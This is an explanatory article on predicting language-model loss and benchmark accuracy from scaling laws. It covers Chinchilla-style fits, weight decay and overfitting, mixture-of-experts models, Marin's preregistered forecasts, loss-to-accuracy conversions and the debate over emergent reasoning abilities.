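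In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that adding parameters and making more passes over a fixed stock of text makes models overfit, so they memorize the training text and get worse on new text. The best setting for weight decay, which pushes parameters to stay small, was 30 times the usual one. With that setting, the loss again fell as a power law in model size, regularly enough for them to estimate the best possible result from the curve's asymptote. The same text can therefore produce a loss curve that turns upwards or one that keeps falling, depending on the weight decay. A forecaster who extrapolated from small runs with the default weight decay would attribute to the data a problem caused partly by the training settings.

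Liu and Gore (2026) are more optimistic still. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that the number of training steps limits pretraining more fundamentally than the supply of unique text, provided the text is good and varied enough. If so, a shortage of text would slow progress less than the Chinchilla formula implies. But they fitted runs in which most of the text was new, so their claim remains a conjecture for heavily repeated text.

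### Width, depth and experts

In an early study, Tay and colleagues compared different architectures under matched pretraining. According to the summary in *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), each architecture had its own curve, and their ranking changed with scale. Curves that cross must differ in more than K. A lab that picks the best architecture among its small models may therefore pick the wrong one for its large model.

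Ordinary changes of shape within one design are less risky. From Chinchilla's runs, Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of a transformer's width to its depth, or number of layers, is about 64. Ratios from 20 to 180 raise the reducible part of the loss by less than 5 percent, which by the exponent above corresponds to at most about 1.3 times the compute. Developers stay well inside that range. Marin's newest model, for example, has a ratio of 128. Extending only one dimension is the main risk. If a lab keeps adding width to a network of fixed depth, the part of the loss that comes from limited depth doesn't shrink, and the curve flattens at a level that was not evident from the narrow models.

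Mixture-of-experts models raise a more basic problem, because Chinchilla's formula has a single N for the number of parameters and these models have two relevant counts. Part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's newest model, 535B-A23B, has 384 experts in a layer and uses 8 of them for a given token, plus 2 that process every token. Of its 535 billion parameters, 23 billion are active at a time. Compute depends on the active count, while the total affects how much the model can store. A lab can keep the ratio of active to total parameters fixed or add a variable for it. Either way it needs new training runs, because constants fitted to dense models, which use every parameter for every token, do not carry over.

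*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's first large mixture-of-experts recipe was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as the project's earlier dense recipe, and 3.6 times as efficient on the hardware it used. A forecast that extended the dense curve would have been too pessimistic by the same factors. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the base version of Snowball, a later Marin model, beats the project's older 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests published with the older model, using a tenth of the training compute. The two models differ in more than architecture, so the tenfold saving should be attributed to the recipe as a whole.

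### Training past the compute-optimal point

Over-training is now normal. In *Reiner Pope*, an interview with a chip designer who used to work at Google, Dwarkesh puts it at perhaps 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter. He attributes this to reinforcement learning, which adds to the case for a small model because the model must generate a lot of text during that training as well.

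Whether the Chinchilla scaling law holds in other settings depends on whether the effects of model size and data on the loss simply add, as its formula assumes. This assumption implies that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Runs close to the best split of compute between model size and data barely test it. Li and colleagues (a different team from that of the *(Mis)Fitting* survey) dropped the assumption in Farseer, a 2025 scaling law whose exponents depend on model size, N.

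Bryant and Liu have a longer list of complaints. They point out that the Chinchilla form goes wrong in three situations:

- As the data or the model shrinks towards nothing, the predicted loss goes to infinity. A real model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which gives a loss of ln V for V possible tokens, or 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000.
- With a fixed amount of text, the predicted loss always falls as the model grows. Real models can overfit.
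- The formula has one symbol for the tokens a model sees and the unique tokens available, so it cannot describe training on repeated text.

Their replacement keeps these apart. With L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing, D for unique tokens and T for all tokens seen,

L = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is nearly equal to h. If overfitting is also negligible and every token is new, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. At Chinchilla's scale, with E at 1.82, a reducible loss of 0.157 corresponds to an h of 0.019, so dividing by 1 + h changes the result by less than 2 percent. For a small run with a loss of 3.5, h is 0.24 and the division removes a fifth of the reducible loss. The division therefore matters mostly for small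 runs, which determine the slope.

Bryant and Liu tested several formulas on five published sets of language-model runs. They fitted each formula to the cheaper runs and predicted roughly the most expensive tenth. One of the sets, by Gadre and colleagues, reaches about 640 tokens per parameter, and another, by Muennighoff's team, contains repeated text. The typical errors in loss, rounded to a tenth of a percent, were:

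| Runs | Chinchilla form | Muennighoff form | Bryant and Liu form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff (repeated text) | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Gadre (over-trained) | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Porian (Kaplan-style schedule) | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The new form fits best on all five, though it has eight free constants and Chinchilla's has five. It did badly on one of the paper's own experiments, which is awkward because that experiment involved training small transformers repeatedly on a collection of children's stories. Its error on the runs that used the most compute was 18 percent, against 8 percent for Muennighoff's form. The result from Kim's team also affects how to interpret the overfitting term. If stronger weight decay removes the upturn, then c, γ and δ describe the training recipe as much as the data. Predicting the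 held-back top tenth of a set of runs is also a much shorter extrapolation than a factor of 300.

Over-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect that formulas for pretraining loss can't measure. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. This matters particularly for reasoning models because they go through a great deal of further training. However, the result concerns one small model and ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

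Engineering failures can also make a forecast wrong. Dial describes a setup in which Marin left out a small penalty that keeps the network's output scores from growing. In over-trained runs, the scores grew until the loss diverged. A forecaster who had seen only shorter runs would have had no reason to expect this.

### Are the exponents fixed?

Much of the above comes down to whether new conditions change K or s, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about this in print. Liu and Gore propose that the exponents are the same for all current language models, whatever the details of data and architecture, and that only the coefficients vary. They borrow the word "universality" from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. Their formula is

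L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

τ is a measure of training time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The power of one third comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's output scores into probabilities. As the predictions become sharply peaked, the signal that drives learning weakens in a way that hardly depends on the data. The width term comes from superposition. A network represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap, and doubling the width roughly halves the resulting interference. The depth term assumes that the layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

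These give the familiar exponents. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D when each token is new, so the loss from limited training falls as D^(−1/3). If compute C is split evenly between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

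Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, a public family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and to the published losses of Chinchilla and Farseer, and it fits well. When they let the time exponent vary in four of the Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that earlier work by the same group estimated the width exponent without fixing it in advance and got 0.91 for open models and 0.88 for Chinchilla's data. The theoretical value is 1. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are, like the Pythia time exponents, close to one third.

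According to the theory, the width term should stop shrinking when the width equals the vocabulary size. The largest model in Delphi, Marin's suite of dense models, has a width of 5,376 and a vocabulary of 128,256. Making the two equal by widening the model at a constant shape would take about 14,000 times the parameters and, if training tokens grew in proportion, nearly 200 million times the compute.

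But the fits are a weaker test than they appear. All three families are dense transformers, and the claim is about what happens when the architecture changes. Liu and Gore also left out Chinchilla runs with too little data and, for the width and depth terms, the two smallest Pythia models because, they say, the formula applies only to large, well-trained networks. That may well be right, but the excluded cases are the ones most likely to deviate from the formula. Liu and Gore describe the universality of the exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

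Wang takes the opposite view, that the exponent depends on how a particular system learns a particular task. In Wang's simplified model, a task consists of many components, and the jth most important contributes an error of j^(−b) until the system learns it. If a system learns the components strictly in order of importance, and the number it has learned grows as R^ρ with resources R, the remaining error falls as R^(−ρ(b−1)), where b depends on the task and ρ on the system. Real systems may skip an important component and learn later ones first, in which case the model gives only a range for the exponent. For example, if b is 1.6 and the number of components learned before the first skipped one grows as R^0.25, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40.

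Most of the measurements Wang cites as evidence that exponents vary come from outside language modelling. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building the symmetries of physics into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. On artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks (which process neighbouring items together) improved faster than transformers. In a simple kind of regression, changing the optimization method changed the exponent for model size. The case closest to current practice is a mixture-of-experts language model that runs its middle layers twice. Its loss fell more steeply with compute than an ordinary one's, but the two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

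Wang also lists contrary results. Volkova and colleagues got more stable extrapolations when they fixed the exponents at values from one optimizer and fitted only a rescaling for each of the others. Liu and Gore cite similar evidence for Muon, a newer optimizer that seems to need less compute than the older Adam by a constant factor, with about the same exponent.

For dense transformers trained on ordinary text, shared exponents look like the better working assumption. Sharing them also fixes two of the five constants, which removes much of the freedom that lets very different curves fit the same runs. The evidence does not cover new architectures, and researchers can easily mistake poor tuning for a real difference, as the dispute over Kaplan's exponent showed. Liu and Gore suggest that some of the conflict arises because the exponent changes during training. Theories based on the statistics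 of language predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches early training, and the steeper one-third law takes over later. If that is correct, fits that include very short runs mix the two regimes and produce a slope that matches neither.

However, agreement on the exponents would not make a forecast precise. Over a factor of 300, the difference between s = 1/6 and s = 0.178 amounts to 7 percent of the remaining reducible loss.

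### Marin's forecasts

The strongest evidence that a scaling law can hold far beyond its data comes from Delphi. According to Marin's model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team used smaller models to forecast the final loss of a run of 10²³ FLOPs, extrapolating by a factor of 300. They published the forecast in advance, and it was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

As a rough guide, the re-fitted Chinchilla constants give a loss of about 2.03 for a run of this size, of which 0.215 is reducible. An error of 0.2 percent is 0.004 nats, equivalent to about 11 percent more or less compute. The loss would have fallen by 0.38 nats over the preceding 300-fold increase in compute, so the error was about 1 percent of the improvement being forecast. The forecast was far more accurate than the extremes that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among acceptable fits at this distance, though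 Delphi tested only one curve against one large run.

The training recipe explains much of the success. Marin trained the suite at fixed compute budgets with the Qwen 3 architecture, one tokenizer and one mixture of public text, and kept the split of compute between parameters and tokens close to optimal. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. Marin set the optimizer's hyperparameters for each run by explicit rules. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the length of the run in tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.19 for the largest run. The optimizer also holds each weight matrix at its initial overall size, so there is no weight decay to tune. Such rules guard against the uneven tuning that distorted Kaplan's exponent.

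Marin then tried the same thing with mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Final loss against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest run | 25 / 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | 25 | 10²³ | within 0.2% |
| 129B-A16B | 16 / 129 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | 10²³ | within 1% |
| Snowball (67B-A2B) | 2 / 67 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ | within 1% |
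| 535B-A23B | 23 / 535 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | no clean comparison |

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model. Dial reports that this run and Snowball's both finished within 1 percent of their targets, with no spikes in the loss. That standard is looser than it sounds, because on the same rough guide 1 percent is a tenth of the reducible loss, or a factor of about 1.7 in compute. Still, Snowball is heavily over-trained, and its result is some of the better evidence that a forecast can stay accurate despite over-training when the team plans for it.

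The forecast for the largest run is harder to check. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, called it a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. In September, a couple of weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the loss matched the predictions so far. The team then changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the context twice before the run ended on 5 November 2026. A final loss below the forecast could mean that the law was slightly wrong or that the new data was better, and nobody can tell which without a second run.

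In every case the team forecast the next run of a recipe it had already fixed. When it moved from dense to mixture-of-experts models, it ran new small models and fitted the curve again. Nobody used Delphi's curve to predict the mixture-of-experts losses, and by Hall's figures such a prediction would have been off by a factor of 6.7 in compute. That single factor doesn't settle whether the law is universal. If only the coefficients changed, the compute saving should be the same at every scale, and checking this would require measurements at several scales.

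Dial explains that one aim of the 535-billion-parameter run was to show that Marin could train large models predictably, and that a design far from the earlier ones would have had to offer enough to make up for the lost evidence of stability. Marin's record therefore comes from architectures that the team chose partly because they scale smoothly. A lab trying to build the best possible model has reason to take more risks with the design, and its forecasts could easily be worse.

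Delphi's test is also limited by how far it extrapolates. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 405B already used 380 times the compute of Delphi's largest run. Predicting results at that scale from the small models in Delphi's fit would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000, and nobody has published a test of an extrapolation that large.

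## Converting predicted loss into predicted benchmark accuracy

Marin's forecast for Delphi came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, but loss does not measure how many mathematics problems a model can solve. Downstream scaling laws predict that kind of score. Researchers build them either in two steps, by predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, or directly, by fitting accuracy against compute.

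### From compute to loss to accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three data sets. They averaged the share of wrong answers over 17 tasks and plotted it against the loss. The points followed an exponential curve:

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error drops as the loss L falls. Such a curve could arise when a task requires ℓ exact tokens in a row. If the model gives each one a probability of e^(−L), it succeeds with probability e^(−ℓL), so its error rate is 1 − e^(−ℓL), which is the formula with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to ℓ.

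Gadre's team fitted loss against compute on five small runs, then fitted error against loss on the same runs plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used the two curves together to predict the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times the compute of all the fitted runs combined. The predictions were off by 0.05 percent of the true value on one data set, 0.14 percent on another and 2.94 percent on the third.

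Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short text, the predicted error rate was off by 26, 80 and 82 percent on the three data sets. If a model gets 40 percent of the questions wrong, an 80 percent error means the forecast was either 8 or 72 percent. Predictions of the average are probably better because errors on different tasks partly cancel, but a forecast for mathematics alone doesn't benefit from this. The accuracy of the predicted average also depended on the one larger model in the fit. Without that model, the error of the best prediction rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

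Many two-step forecasts replace the exponential with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested one that amounts to

Accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, b + a is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k is the steepness. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta used a similar curve for Llama 3, with the log-probability of the correct answer in place of the general loss.

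Small errors in predicted loss can become larger errors in predicted accuracy. For example, on a four-choice test with the invented but plausible constants b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0, a model with a loss of 2.00 scores 60 percent. A forecast loss of 1.98, an error of 1 percent, gives a predicted score of 63.5 percent. At a loss of 2.30, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error of 0.02 nats changes the predicted score by only 0.7 points. Marin's mixture-of-experts forecasts, which were within 1 percent on loss, could therefore be off by several points on a benchmark where the curve is steep.

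Errors in the sigmoid's constants can distort the predicted accuracy more than errors in the predicted loss. When L is well above L₀, the curve is almost exactly b + a·e^(−k(L − L₀)), which is Gadre's exponential written for accuracy. Results from weak models therefore show how fast accuracy starts to rise but give almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose the true constants were a = 0.35 and L₀ = 2.07, so that the ceiling is 60 percent instead of 95. The two curves agree to within about 0.1 percentage points at every loss above 2.3, but at a loss of 1.9 the curve with the higher ceiling predicts 76 percent and the other predicts 55.

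### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Gadre's team chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model, with 154 million parameters, beat guessing by 10 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard.

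They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups: those where accuracy fell as models improved, those where it rose and fell, those where it showed no trend, those where it improved too noisily to support a fit, and "breakthrough" tasks, where it stayed flat and then rose steeply. A sigmoid can describe a breakthrough after the fact, so the 39 percent partly reflects a strict definition. But results from small models on the flat part would not have shown when the rise would start.

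Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed that changing the validation text, on which researchers measure loss, can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, which also contains code. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared far better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better with one validation text and C4 with the other.

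The likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a higher loss on code than its ability in English would suggest. Estimating its English ability from that loss will therefore produce an underestimate. This is a serious problem when comparing training data, but a much smaller one when a developer keeps the data fixed and only adds compute.

The third finding concerns tasks that appeared in two projects. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with 200 checkpoints from a project by Magnusson and colleagues, using the same validation text for both. Of the ten tasks the projects shared, three scaled differently:

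- CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's data and followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no trend in Magnusson's data, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged over Gadre's wider range.
- MMLU improved in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

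The 39 percent is not an estimate of the chance that a forecast for a leading model will work. All the evidence comes from two projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that these may share biases the reanalysis could not detect. Magnusson's models have at most a billion parameters and Gadre's at most 6.9 billion. The small models that Gadre's team used for screening scored close to chance on 29 of the 46 tasks, so a missing trend on those tasks is unsurprising. But weak models can't explain every failure, because CommonsenseQA passed the screening and still scaled irregularly.

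### How wrong answers affect multiple-choice scores

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that one cause of such irregularities is that a multiple-choice score depends partly on the probabilities a model gives to the listed wrong answers. The loss doesn't include these, since it depends only on the probability given to the correct text.

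Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.02, and the wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The rest of the probability goes to text that is not among the choices. The model gets the question right because the correct answer has the highest probability of the four. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 and one of the wrong answers 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower, a large improvement.

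Schaeffer's team tested how often this matters by evaluating five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed choices, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. The Brier score, a graded measure of how far the probabilities are from the correct answer, brought no improvement because it also depends on the wrong choices.

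Correlations for single questions do not show whether the average over a whole benchmark is predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel in the average, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer. Many benchmark averages still follow a smooth curve. But the curve's shape depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one, so forecasters have to measure it for each benchmark and cannot derive it from the loss. Predicting the probability of each wrong answer might help. Schaeffer's team found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but at a given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

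This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. In a mathematics test where the model writes out its own answer, no fixed list of wrong answers competes with the right one, so irregular scaling on such tests needs another explanation.

### Whether equal loss means equal accuracy

Two-step forecasts also assume that models with the same loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adopts this as a working assumption for models trained on the same data, based on the finding in *LLMs on the Line* that the relationship between losses on different texts depends mainly on the training data.

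*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for predicting accuracy from loss. Its runs differed in model size and in how they stretched a limited supply of text, yet average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss. On harder tests, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems), accuracy was too close to zero to be useful, so the study tracked the probability of the correct answer instead. It therefore did not test the conversion from loss to accuracy on the kind of task that matters most here.

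Loss does not always predict accuracy, however. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay during pretraining, and measures their accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Some models with similar losses had different accuracy, and in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, of two designs for very deep networks, the one with slightly lower training loss did worse on downstream tasks.

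Lower loss still tended to go with better scores in the weight-decay study, so loss has some predictive value despite these exceptions. But the exceptions add an error that a more accurate loss forecast won't remove. The weight-decay result is more relevant to reasoning models because it concerns accuracy after further training.

### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, argue that researchers have blamed benchmarks for errors that come from the two-step method. They fit accuracy, Q, directly to training compute:

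−log Q = A/C^α

A and α differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Solving for Q gives Q = exp(−A/C^α), which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If α is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves −log Q. A model that starts at 4 percent would rise to 20, 45, 67 and 82 percent with successive tenfold increases.

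The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mix of 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematical reasoning. Their main law assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, and an extended version lets that ratio vary. They fitted the main law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, which had the largest error of the twelve.

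Krajewski and colleagues compared predicting benchmark accuracy directly with predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy. The direct law had a mean relative error of 1.96 percent, against 6.35 percent for the two-step method with a sigmoid and 6.67 percent with a straight line. They attribute the gap to errors in the predicted loss that the second step amplifies. They describe these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the direct law's error over all twelve was 4.72 percent. The 1.96 percent figure matches its average on just five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The evidence that the direct method is better therefore seems to leave out mathematics and code.

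The good results also depend on several conditions. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their scores were too noisy. When the team trained models on C4 alone, scores on general question answering still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. All the models shared one training recipe, and none had gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The basic formula assumes that enough compute leads to a perfect score, but mislabelled questions can prevent this.

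A direct law, however, can miss improvements in the training recipe, because compute does not reflect them. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted accuracy to compute and prompt length, using versions of two Llama 2 models. They then predicted the scores of five other models, three from Google's Gemma 2 family, on arithmetic, common sense and translation. Fourteen of the fifteen errors were below 10 points. The other was 26 points, because the smallest Gemma model did much better on common sense than expected for its compute. A two-step law might have predicted part of this difference, since a better recipe usually lowers the loss.

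OpenAI had some success with a direct law as early as 2023. Krajewski and colleagues recount that the company forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average changed smoothly with scale, even though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

### Learned predictors and proxy metrics

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, that predicts how a language model's accuracy will change during the rest of its training. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. They trained it on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 data sets.

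Given the first 20 percent of a new run, NeuNeu predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points. Sigmoids that convert loss to accuracy, one for each task, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true loss at every later point in the run, which a real forecaster would have to predict. An error of 3.56 points can therefore remain even when the loss forecast is perfect.

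In other ways, the comparison favored NeuNeu. Each sigmoid had to fit runs on 24 different data sets, although the link between loss and accuracy depends on the data. The sigmoids also did not use the new run's early scores. A version of NeuNeu given only those scores achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over the sigmoids. Adding token probabilities produced the rest, while adding the average loss did not help.

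NeuNeu also estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well. Its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the true scores. However, it only works on a training run that has already started, and going from the first fifth of a run to the end is only a fivefold extrapolation. The tests also didn't include tasks in which the model must write out an answer.

Another approach is to replace general loss with a measure closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's written solution and record how well its predictions match the expert's next token at each step. Their measures include how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable and how uncertain the model is at each position. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave them 80 proxy metrics to choose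 from. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of the solution, so the metrics can improve before the benchmark score does.

They used the metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A weighted combination of the metrics, tuned on other benchmarks, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with only 0.36 for loss on general web text. The low correlation is a reason not to compare different developers' models by loss. It doesn't show that loss fails to rank models within one family, because these models differed in both training data and post-training.

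Patel and colleagues tested forecasting on a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times later. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy metric was the best predictor on five of the ten. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated only the metrics, not accuracy. No single metric worked best on every benchmark, so a forecaster also needs a reliable way to choose one in advance.

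### How far the results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims about loss and accuracy. The first is that models with equal loss get equal scores, and the second is that the curve of score against loss is simple enough to extend beyond the data. Lourie and Cho worked on both the 2025 and 2026 papers, whose positions are compatible. The later paper accepts the first claim when the training data is fixed, but still cites the 39 percent as evidence that many curves are hard to extend. Every model in a family could follow the same curve, and that curve could still have a sharp bend that doesn't show up in the small models' results.

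The successful forecasts also had easier conditions than the 46 tasks in the 2025 study:

| Work | Predicts accuracy from | Distance of the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss | 20 times the compute | Up to 3% of the average error rate, up to 82% for one task |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
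| Hu and colleagues | Early scores and token probabilities | Up to 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Match with expert solutions | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points |

Krajewski and colleagues find that a single formula describes all twelve of their benchmarks, but Hu and colleagues hold that no simple formula can cover the variety of behaviour across tasks. The twelve are popular tests on which models of this size improve steadily, so they provide little evidence about tasks where accuracy stalls or falls. Fitting the direct law to Gadre's 46 tasks would be a fairer test of the two views.

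A developer can reasonably expect an error of 2 to 6 points if the recipe stays fixed, the existing models already score well above chance and the planned run uses less than ten times the compute. Forecasts of hard reasoning rarely meet those conditions. The loss of the Delphi models was very predictable, for example, but their accuracy on GSM8K was harder to forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard direct law to the accuracy of Delphi models with up to 10²² FLOPs and used it to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³ model. The forecast was 12 points below the actual score of 25.9 percent, even though it extrapolated only tenfold, much less than Marin's forecast of the loss. The smaller models had scored close to zero on GSM8K, so there was almost no trend to fit.

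## Forecasting reasoning benchmarks on which small models score near zero

Forecasters often have no trend to fit on reasoning tests, as happened with the smaller Delphi models on GSM8K. These tests usually score only the final answer, so one mistake in a long solution can make a model get the whole problem wrong.

### How mistakes compound

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p¹⁰:

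| Accuracy per step | Score on ten-step problems |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50 to 80 percent adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds 49. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that a curve such as xⁿ can look like a sudden jump when researchers have measured only a few points on it.

Compounding alone does not make a score unpredictable. If a model gets each of a problem's n steps right with independent probability p, then −log(score) = −n log p. If −log p falls as a power of compute, so does −log(score), with a coefficient n times as large. This has the same form as the direct law that Krajewski's team fitted, so in principle a forecaster could fit it to very low scores.

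Scores near zero are hard to measure. A model with a true score of 0.1 percent has a 77 percent chance of solving none of 256 problems in one attempt each. If it solves one, its measured score is about four times its true score. Measuring the score to within about a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 attempts. A model can also score above zero by guessing, since always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set scores 2.6 percent on the test set.

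The independence assumption is also doubtful. Problems differ in difficulty. If a model gets 99 percent of steps right on half the problems and 61 percent on the other half, it averages 80 percent per step but scores 46 percent, not the 11 percent the formula predicts. Models can also catch their own mistakes. If a model repairs half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises from 80 to 90 percent, and its expected score rises from 11 to 35 percent. But an early misunderstanding can make every later step harder. The formula explains why scores stay low and then climb steeply, but it is a poor way to calculate a score from measured accuracy per step.

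### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that simply extrapolating smaller models' scores could not predict such abilities, and included multi-step reasoning among their examples.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came mostly from the choice of metric. Scores jumped suddenly under hard metrics, such as exact match, but often improved smoothly on the same tasks under soft metrics, such as the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer and his colleagues also designed an experiment to produce apparent emergence in image models, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

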